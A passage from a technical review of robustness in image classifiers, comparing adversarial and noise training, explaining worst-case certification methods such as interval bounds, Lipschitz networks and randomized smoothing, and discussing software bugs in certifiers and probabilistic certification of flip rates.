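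*PRBench* concludes that tolerance of noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggests that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at noise alone. However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and takes ten times as long. It also generalizes less well. Its survival rate in noise of up to 0.03 was 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 4.8 points for noise augmentation.

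The ranking also depends on excluding images that the network misclassifies without noise. Multiplying the survival rate by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. For noise of up to 0.03, this share is 93.3% with noise augmentation and 83.5% with adversarial training. For noise of up to 0.08, the shares are 85.6% and 82.1%. At 0.12, adversarial training has a higher share than noise augmentation, 79.5% compared with 66.4%, but a network trained on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6%.

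With a large pretrained vision transformer, even ordinary training does slightly better than adversarial training by this measure (86.7% against 85.6% at 0.12). Adversarial training therefore makes noise less likely to change a correct answer, but it often results in lower accuracy.

*PRBench* defends its scoring by arguing that a network shouldn't get credit for being "robustly wrong", and criticizes Robey and colleagues for including misclassified images. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each prediction with the correct label, so an image that stays misclassified counts as a failure.

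When both studies count all test images, they agree closely on adversarial training, with models classifying about 82% of images correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. They disagree about the other methods. Probabilistically robust learning reaches 88.6% in Robey and colleagues' experiments and 83.2% in *PRBench*. Noise augmentation reaches 79.2% in Robey and colleagues' experiments, no better than ordinary training, but 89.4% in *PRBench*, where it beat every other method in the comparison. Differences in training settings may be responsible, so a small lead on this measure isn't strong evidence that a new method is better.

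A newer method improves stability in heavy noise but loses some protection against attacks. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) search for harmful perturbations with an attack that adds fresh noise at every step, then give less weight to those with a high loss. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised the survival rate at the highest noise level from 59.0% with standard adversarial training to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy under the C&W attack from 22.0% to 16.0%. At the lowest noise level, the gains were at most 1.5 points across the four combinations of network and dataset.

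The weights don't seem to explain much of this. The suggested weight is $e^{-0.001\mathcal L}$, so a loss of 10 lowers an image's weight by only 1%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, removing the weights left the survival rate at 59.8%. In theory, with exact weights and enough samples, the method would minimize the average loss under Gaussian noise, as noise augmentation does. The main comparison omits noise augmentation, so it can't show whether the more complicated method is worth the extra computation.

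### Fog, contrast and the size of the attack

Adversarial training and noise training both helped Ford and colleagues' networks with noise and blur but hurt them in fog and at low contrast. To explain this, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) split images into wave patterns in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across a picture, and high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next.

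They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of training greatly reduced sensitivity to high frequencies but increased it to the lowest ones. With noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

Their explanation is that ordinary networks use fine detail that people can barely see. An ImageNet classifier trained and tested on only this detail was right more than half the time. Noise and attacks make the detail unreliable, so training against them makes a network rely more on coarse patterns, which fog and low contrast distort.

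Training on low-frequency noise reduced accuracy on foggy images, although this account suggests it should help. Yin and colleagues matched the noise to fog's average strength at each frequency, and accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has a structure that random waves with the same strengths lack. Training with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes, helped with nearly all the corruptions.

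Later studies initially disagreed about whether adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions overall. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that standard adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet and MNIST images, again especially those with fog or low contrast.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, showed that the effect of adversarial training on accuracy under corruption depends heavily on the size of the attacks used in training. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training gave an accuracy of about 74.5%. Adversarial training with the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. Raising the limit further lowers accuracy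 on both clean and corrupted images, so the network that best resists attacks is not the best choice for corruptions.

This corrects the claim that adversarial training can't help with corruptions in general, but every method that Kireev and colleagues tested, including noise augmentation, still did worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Their own variant, which limits a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, did better.

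They also found a flaw in a common form of noise augmentation. A network trained only on images with Gaussian noise of one fixed standard deviation had its lowest loss near that noise level and a higher loss on cleaner images. Adding noise to only half of the training images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit reached only 83.4%, although the test corruptions include Gaussian noise, which favours noise augmentation.

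### What transfers, and what nobody has tested

Ford and colleagues found that noise training can move the nearest error further away, but a network trained this way can still fail completely in *PRBench*. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel value can have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74. A 1% error rate in noise with $\sigma=0.1$ implies a distance to the nearest error of only 0.23, less than a seventh of that norm, so the attack can still reach an error after the boundary has moved a little.

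Training on random perturbations protects much better against the worst case when a few numbers describe each perturbation. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random flips, small rotations, changes of scale and crops, and the highest loss they found within this set fell from 5.6 to 2.0. Training on random pixel noise lowered the loss under attack only from 18.1 to 14.2. Random samples probably come close to the worst case much more often when only a few numbers vary than when thousands of pixel values do.

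Training against one attack doesn't guarantee protection even against another attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack classified only 0.01% of images correctly under PGD, even though both attacks change pixel values within a size limit. The benefit against random noise can disappear too. A wide ResNet trained the same way kept 21.0% of its right answers at the highest noise level, about the same as after ordinary training.

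For many ordinary changes, there is no evidence of transfer in either direction. These comparisons involve image classifiers, most trained on small pictures, and the corruption tests measure accuracy, which can stay the same when some answers become wrong and others become right. The comparisons don't show whether adversarial training makes answers more stable when a photograph shifts by one pixel or its exposure changes slightly, and they don't test reworded prompts or rounding in language models.

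## What does a worst-case certificate guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A worst-case certificate guarantees that no perturbation in a stated set changes a classifier's answer. Researchers can compute a certificate by following the whole set of perturbed inputs through the network, building the network with a known Lipschitz constant, or replacing the classifier with a smoothed one. The certificate usually covers a small ball in the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, which excludes many of the ordinary changes that flip answers.

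### Following a set of inputs through the network

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for every input value and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, $x_1=x_2=0.5$, and each may change by up to 0.1. The network computes $a=x_1+x_2$ and $b=x_1-x_2$, then the score difference

$$\ell=a-4.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b),$$

and it answers "class 1" if $\ell$ is positive. The range of $a$ is 0.8 to 1.2, and the range of $b$ is $-0.2$ to 0.2, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ is at most 0.2. The lower bound on $\ell$ is therefore $0.8-0.9=-0.1$. Since this is negative, the method gives no certificate.

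Yet no allowed perturbation changes the answer. For $a$ to be 0.8, both inputs must be 0.4, but for $b$ to be 0.2, $x_1$ must be 0.6. These two extremes can't occur together, but the intervals don't reflect that. A solver can prove the result by splitting the problem into two cases. If $b\le0$, then $\ell=a$, which is at least 0.8. If $b\ge0$, then $\ell=-3.5x_1+5.5x_2$, which is at least 0.1.

Each ReLU that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about $10^{15}$. Practical solvers avoid most of the splitting by bounding each ReLU between straight lines, which preserves some information about how the neurons depend on one another. The leading solver, α,β-CROWN, combines these linear bounds with case splitting. It won the annual competition for these tools every year from 2021 to 2025 (Le and Cao, 2026, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness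 Across Model Seeds*). But these methods still need too much memory and time to be practical for complex architectures and large images.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

If we know a network's Lipschitz constant $L$, we can compute the certified radius $m(x)/(\sqrt2\,L)$ with a single run of the network. The margin $m(x)$ is a difference between two scores, so it equals the dot product of the scores with a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and $-1$. The $\sqrt2$ is the length of that vector.

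For an ordinary deep network, the product of the layers' norms is too loose an estimate of $L$ to be useful, mainly because each layer stretches a different direction most. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem because they stretch no direction more than any other. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W=I$, which means that it leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so the product of the norms is exactly 1. If the activation functions also never increase distances, the whole network has $L\le1$.

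After an ordinary training step, the matrices would no longer be orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by $e^A$, where $A^\top=-A$. Since $(e^A)^\top e^A=e^{-A}e^A=I$, the result is still orthogonal. The steps are small, so $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$ is often a good enough approximation of $e^A$, and *LipNeXt* corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

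Convolutions need a similar restriction. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore moves information between positions by shifting some of its channels, and does the rest with the orthogonal matrices.

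A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because dividing every score by 10 shrinks $L$ and the margin by the same factor and leaves the certified radius unchanged. Training has to enlarge the margins too. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet-56, a perturbation of size about 0.07 can erase a margin of 10.2. A network with $L=1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

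This approach doesn't extend easily to transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing avoids the need to analyse the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$. For an input $x$, $g$ returns the answer that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to $x$. If $f$ gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then $g$'s answer stays the same for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

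$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, this is 1.16.

The proof asks how much damage a perturbation $\delta$ could do. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Many different classifiers answer "A" on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues prove that the one that answers "A" least often on the moved cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of "A" answers after the move is

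$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well, so the result holds for a base network of any size or design. It is also the best possible guarantee from these probabilities alone, because the flat classifier does change its answer just beyond the radius.

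Brau and colleagues show that $R$ is again a margin divided by a gain. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to each class's probability under noise gives a function of $x$ with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however large the base network's constant is. The difference between two such functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the difference at $x$ by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$.

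### What 100,000 samples can certify

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run $f$ on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer. They then run it on 100,000 new copies, calculate a lower confidence limit for $p_A$, and assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up.

Suppose all 100,000 copies give the same answer. If the true probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^{100{,}000}$. The lower limit at 99.9% confidence is the value of $p$ for which this equals 0.001:

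$$p=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.999931,\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.999931)\approx3.8\,\sigma.$$

The largest radius this procedure can certify is $3.8\sigma$, even for a classifier that gives every image the same answer and therefore has an infinite true radius. A million samples would raise the limit only to about $4.3\sigma$, and 10,000 would lower it to $3.2\sigma$.

More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports both effects for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 samples per image. With $\sigma=0.25$, it classified 86.6% of images correctly but could certify none at radius 1, since its limit was 0.8. With $\sigma=1$, it certified 19.3% at radius 1 but classified only 48.0% correctly without any perturbation.

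The smoothed classifier also has to run the underlying network many times for each image. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could make it abstain more often by perturbing an image until the vote is nearly tied, even if the perturbation stays within the certified radius.

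### Why it doesn't matter that noise rarely finds attacks

Sutton and colleagues showed that random noise is a very inefficient way to find an attack. This isn't a serious problem for smoothing, which uses noise to build a different classifier, $g$, rather than to search for attacks on $f$. If $f$ is wrong on one noisy copy in a million, testing it on 100,000 copies would probably miss the error, and an attacker might still find it. But $g$ takes a majority vote over noisy copies, so such rare errors can't change its answer. An attacker would have to move the input so far that another answer becomes the most common among its noisy copies.

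The base classifier $f$ remains as vulnerable as before, so the certificate does not protect anyone who runs $f$ once on the original image, without noise and voting.

Smoothing alone may not add much robustness. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear two-class classifier leaves it unchanged. Ford and colleagues found that many images behave as if the decision boundary near them were flat, so much of the benefit probably comes from making the base classifier $f$ more accurate on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues do this by training $f$ on noisy images, and later methods remove most of the noise before classification.

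Ford and colleagues' law contains the same expression as the smoothing radius. If $\mu$ is the error rate of $f$ on noisy copies of an image and $p_A=1-\mu$ is the probability of the correct answer, then

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, both sides are 0.23. The smoothed classifier $g$ is correct everywhere within 0.23 of the original image, so 0.23 is a lower bound on the distance from that image to an error of $g$. For the base classifier $f$, 0.23 is an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, as described earlier. Both bounds are exact when the boundary of $f$ is flat.

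### How much networks can certify now

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues report some of the highest figures for ImageNet in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). They use a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, to remove the noise that smoothing adds before they classify the image. The diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, which leaves small errors in the image, so they train the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as harmful as possible.

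The table compares their results with others on ImageNet. A dash means that the paper gives no figure for that radius.

| Method | Accuracy with no perturbation | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Lipschitz constant, trained for radius 0.14 (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| Known Lipschitz constant, trained for radius 1 (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% | – |
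| Smoothing, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 57–67% | – | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing, noise chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 74.0% | – | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Smoothing, retrained classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68–79% | – | 74% | 64% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Sun and colleagues address the trade-off between small and large radii by choosing the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each image. A second smoothed classifier picks the level and certifies that its choice stays the same within some distance. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of failure add up. On ImageNet, this did better than a similar earlier method at radii of 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed noise level of 0.5 did better still at those radii, certifying 64.4% of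 images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. At radius 2, a fixed level of 1 certified 24.0%. The method is therefore a compromise for users who want one classifier for all radii.

Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet photographs than networks with a known Lipschitz constant do. Hu and colleagues object that it takes too many runs per image, in the thousands, and that its certificates can be false, since the usual settings allow a 0.1% chance of error per image. Their networks, which have a known Lipschitz constant, were still gaining accuracy with size at 2 billion parameters, the largest they tried. On CIFAR-10, with generated images added to the training data, a smaller version classified 92.7% of images correctly and certified 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42.

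### What a norm ball leaves out

All these radii are small compared with everyday changes to a photograph. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, changes each value by 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Shifts are much longer. Suppose that neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05 on average, measured as a root mean square. A one-pixel shift then has an $\ell_2$ length of about

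$$0.05\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx19.$$

To certify this radius with 100,000 samples, smoothing would need a noise standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 5, which is five times the whole range of pixel values and would hide the picture completely. Switching to the $\ell_\infty$ norm doesn't help, because a shift can change a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white.

A ball can also be too large, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with the certified digit classifier, which gave the same answer even when one digit was changed into another. The same radius may therefore include changes that should alter the answer and exclude a shift that should not alter it.

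Certificates for text have a similar problem. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies text classifiers against a stated number of edits. If one edit means one character, a certificate for a medical prompt containing "5 mg" would guarantee the same answer for "50 mg".

### Certificates for shifts, rotations and other transformations

A shift or rotation takes only a few numbers to describe, so a certificate can cover a range of those numbers instead of a ball of pixel changes. For whole-pixel shifts, trying every one may be enough. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction produce 25 versions of a photograph, and running the network on each shows whether any changes the answer. The alias-free convolutional networks described earlier don't need this test for cyclic shifts.

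We can't test every rotation angle, but we can certify a range of them by smoothing with random angles instead of pixel noise. Suppose the angles are Gaussian with a standard deviation of $s$. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any function, including one that takes an angle, rotates the picture by it and returns the network's answer. The majority vote therefore stays the same for any further rotation of less than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is about 23 degrees when $s=10$ degrees and $p_A=0.99$.

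This argument assumes that rotating a picture twice is the same as rotating it once by the sum of the angles. With real pixels, each rotation blends neighbouring values and cuts off corners, so a complete proof must also bound the resulting error. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites two works on certifying image transformations by smoothing, including a 2021 method called TSS (transformation-specific smoothing). A certificate for rotations covers only rotations, so a picture that is both rotated and compressed would need a different one.

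### Certified answers and security

A certificate applies to the input a system receives, which an attacker may already have changed, so it doesn't show whether that input is genuine or whether the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness therefore doesn't yet provide security. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certified radius learns where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

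A certificate still gives some information about an input that may have been attacked. Suppose the received image has a certified radius of 1, and an attacker changed the original by less than 1. The original then lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the model's answer. This reasoning depends on knowing a limit on the attacker, and a real attacker could use a larger perturbation, rotate the image or plant a hidden weakness during training. The objection therefore mainly concerns what people may infer from the word "certified", and doesn't show that the theorems are wrong.

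### How much the training seed matters

Changing only the random seed before training can greatly affect how many inputs a solver certifies. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy, and gave α,β-CROWN up to five minutes to certify each of 100 images per network. With perturbations of up to 0.007 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the solver certified 54.3% of the images on average. The standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 percentage points, although the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points.

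The figure is so large partly because certification falls steeply around this size. The average fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, about 30 points for every 0.001. So 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or roughly 14%, in the perturbation size that a network can tolerate.

On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with or without frost, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. Le and Cao also divided each set of 100 images in half. On MNIST, seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, but this relationship was much weaker on the Mars photographs. Choosing the best seed on one set of images may therefore not help on new ones.

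Le and Cao compare these variations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. But Le and Cao's networks were small and were trained in the ordinary way, while many of the papers' methods train networks specifically to be certifiable, which might make their results more or less variable. The comparison is a good reason to repeat such experiments with several seeds, but it doesn't show that the reported improvements were due to chance. It also doesn't invalidate any individual certificate, since each applies to a particular trained network.

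### When the program differs from the proof

A software mistake can invalidate a certificate even if the theorem behind it is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three such mistakes in an existing program for networks with a known Lipschitz constant.

In the most dramatic case, researchers took an ordinary MNIST classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. This doesn't change the network's answers or its true Lipschitz constant, but once the weights were small enough, a bug made the certification program calculate far too small a constant. The program then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58. For 8,682 of the images it certified, the researchers found a perturbation within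 that radius that changed the network's answer.

A second bug made the program certify, at any radius, any input whose scores were all equal, although an exact tie is the least stable case possible. The third problem was that floating-point rounding turned very small Lipschitz constants into zero.

A certificate can also be wrong when the code has no bugs. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a layer's norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large.

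Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The program first calculates upper bounds on how fast each difference between two scores can change, then compares the actual differences with those bounds for each answer. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, but some floating-point problems remain, presumably because the network itself still runs with rounded numbers. The program handles only networks of fully connected ReLU layers.

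Solvers have similar problems. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose floating-point errors, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. They also report that in the 2025 solver competition, the same problem produced different results on different hardware.

Rounding also matters for *LipNeXt*, because its certificates rely on every matrix being orthogonal, and Hu and colleagues train it in BF16. For illustration, if 32 layers each had a norm of 1.01 instead of 1, the network could enlarge distances by a factor of up to 1.37, and certificates that assume $L=1$ would overstate the guaranteed radius by 37%.

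### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

Certifying every input by smoothing wastes computation if most inputs are harmless. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this computation with a proxy, a quick rule that approves or rejects an answer. For example, the proxy could run the network on one noisy copy of the input and approve the answer if the top score exceeds a threshold.

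To set the threshold, they calculate full certificates for a small set of unlabelled images and make the proxy stricter until it rarely approves an image that the full certificate rejects. The target has to allow for attacks. Suppose false approvals should stay below 5% for perturbations of length up to 0.14, with $\sigma=0.5$. By the smoothing formula, the rate on noisy versions of unattacked images then has to stay below

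$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{0.14}{0.5}\Big)\approx2.7\%.$$

On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing used 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the answer and 1,950 to certify it, and certified 70.1% of images. The proxy needed one run for the certification step and approved 56.1%. Using the full certificate only for images that the proxy rejected raised the total approved to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image. The total is higher than with smoothing alone because the proxy also approves some images that the full certificate would reject.

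The guarantee covers the worst perturbation within the radius, but only on average over images. Up to 5% of images may be approved even though an attack has changed their answers, and these failures could all fall in one class. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could therefore concentrate on those where the proxy fails.

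## How can tolerance of random variation be certified, and when is that enough?

For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a perturbation distribution $\omega$, a probabilistic certificate guarantees that

$$\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest acceptable flip probability. If the evidence comes from sampling, the certificate also needs a confidence level. This guarantee can be enough if real perturbations follow $\omega$, flips are rare enough for the number of uses, and no process steers inputs towards the network's failures.

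### Counting flips

The simplest method is to run the network on $n$ independently perturbed copies of the input. If the flip probability were $\kappa$, the chance of seeing no flips would be $(1-\kappa)^n$. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\kappa)}\approx\frac{3}{\kappa}.$$

If $n$ runs produce no flip, we can be 95% confident that the flip probability is below about $3/n$. Establishing a limit of 1% takes 299 runs without a flip, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. A test that allows one flip needs 4.7 million runs to establish the one-in-a-million limit, and the tester has to choose between the two tests before starting the runs.

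The formula is a special case of the exact binomial test, which Mu and Lim (2025) recommend in *Get Global Guarantees* over reporting only the observed share of flips. They point out that Robey and colleagues used only 100 perturbations per image. Even if none of them causes a flip, the true rate could be 3%, so 100 perturbations can't establish a limit of 1%.

The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, and the perturbation can be anything a program can generate. Zhao lists studies that apply such methods to rotated and shifted images and to image-generator prompts with changed characters.

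The confidence level applies to each image separately, so the test may wrongly pass up to 5% of the images whose flip probability is above the limit. Certifying 10,000 images at a limit of one in a million, with 95% confidence that all the certificates are correct, takes about 12 million runs per image, or 120 billion in total.

### Estimating very rare flips

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate much smaller probabilities with multilevel splitting. Instead of waiting for a flip, this method tracks how close the perturbed copies come to one:

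1. Draw 10,000 perturbed copies and record how far the original answer's score leads the best other score on each.
2. Keep the 1,000 copies with the smallest lead, and use the largest lead among them as a threshold.
3. Duplicate these copies at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each one by up to 1,000 small random steps that preserve the noise distribution, rejecting any step that takes the lead above the threshold.
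4. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the copies have a different answer.

Each round keeps a tenth of the copies, so it multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If 30% of the copies have flipped after five rounds, the estimate is $0.1^5\times0.3$, or three in a million.

A round of splitting takes about 10 million runs of the network, so the simple test needs fewer runs when the limit is one in a million. Splitting needs fewer when flips are rarer. For a probability of one in a trillion, it takes roughly 110 million runs, while the simple test would need three trillion.

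Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and exact solvers had shown that 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and of none of the other 328. Simple sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting.

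The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Its estimates agreed with simple sampling wherever flips were common enough to compare the two.

In another experiment, they trained an MNIST classifier to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel and estimated its flip probability on 50 images during training. Robustness to random perturbations of up to 0.2 improved, but robustness to perturbations of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. The worst-case method used in training couldn't check either larger size because it ran out of memory.

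Finding a flip by splitting proves that the answer can change, but finding none proves little. The method stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below a preset threshold. It relies on the lead shrinking gradually on the way to a flip, so it could miss a small pocket of wrong answers surrounded by confident right ones. Its random steps also explore the possible perturbations imperfectly, which can bias the estimate. The estimate therefore has no guaranteed confidence level and is not strictly a certificate.

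### Bounds without sampling

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on the flip probability without sampling. It starts from the linear bounds that worst-case solvers compute. For every input $x'$ whose values differ from those of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$, the original answer's lead over another class is at least $a\cdot x'+b$, for some vector $a$ and constant $b$. Let $\mu=a\cdot x+b$ be this bound at the unperturbed input.

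In the worst case, every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which lowers the bound by $\epsilon\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A worst-case certificate therefore needs $\mu>\epsilon\|a\|_1$. If the pixels instead vary independently and symmetrically within the same range, most of their effects cancel. For positive $\mu$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent variables strays from its mean, gives

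$$\Pr[\text{this class overtakes the original answer}]\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\epsilon^2\|a\|_2^2}\Big).$$

A limit of 0.01% is met if $\mu\ge4.3\,\epsilon\|a\|_2$. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image had equal weight, $\|a\|_1$ would be 28 times $\|a\|_2$, so with fixed linear bounds the certified $\epsilon$ would be 6.5 times as large as in the worst case.

The actual gains were smaller:

| Network | Worst-case limit per pixel | Limit with a flip probability of 0.01% | Ratio |
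|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 fully connected layers | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, 4 fully connected layers | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.0375 | 0.1311 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR, 7 fully connected layers | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 1.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer convolutional | 0.0725 | 0.0737 | 1.0 |

The linear bounds get looser as $\epsilon$ grows, especially in deep networks. For a five-layer CIFAR network, raising the allowed flip probability from 0.01% to 95% increased the certified limit only from 0.00264 to 0.00265, because the looseness of the bounds determined the result. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines linear bounds with sampling, for cases where exact methods don't finish or give results that are too conservative.

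The "99.99% confidence" that Weng and colleagues report is the probability that the noise leaves the network's answer unchanged. It isn't statistical confidence, since the proof involves no sampling.

Their results for Gaussian noise are only approximate, because the linear bounds hold only when every pixel stays within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The researchers choose a standard deviation of at most $\epsilon/3$, which keeps each pixel in this range at least 99.7% of the time. But at a standard deviation of $\epsilon/3$, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would stay in range only about 12% of the time if the noise were independent across pixels.

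### Probability over perturbations or over inputs?

A flip rate of 1% could mean that the prediction for every image changes under 1% of perturbations, or that the predictions for 1% of images change under all of them. In the first case, taking a second photograph will probably fix an error. In the second, some users get an unstable answer every time.

Mu and Lim argue that the term "probabilistic robustness" is ambiguous because the probability can be over the choice of input or over perturbations of a single input. They also object to combining several thresholds in one score. A typical score is the share of images for which a test concludes, at significance level $\alpha$, that at most a fraction $\kappa$ of perturbations cause an error. Raising $\kappa$ or $\alpha$ lets more images pass, so scores computed with different settings aren't comparable.

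Their alternative, "tower robustness", is the probability of a correct answer when both the image and the perturbation are random. It has no thresholds, and it is at least as high as the share of images with a worst-case certificate for the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Robey and colleagues' method scored at least 90.6%, while the guaranteed score for an adversarially trained network was slightly above 80%. Much of this gap probably arises because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images.

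Tower robustness makes scores comparable, but an average failure rate of 1% could mean that every image fails under 1% of perturbations or that 1% of images fail under all of them. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) found a difference of this kind between CIFAR-10 networks trained on random noise and on attacks. The noise-trained network had the better average, but it classified many images correctly under some perturbations and incorrectly under others. The adversarially trained network classified nearly every image either almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly.

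In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) plot, for each threshold $t$, the share of inputs whose flip probability is at most $t$. The curve keeps the two probabilities separate, and users can read it at the flip probability they can tolerate, such as one in a million.

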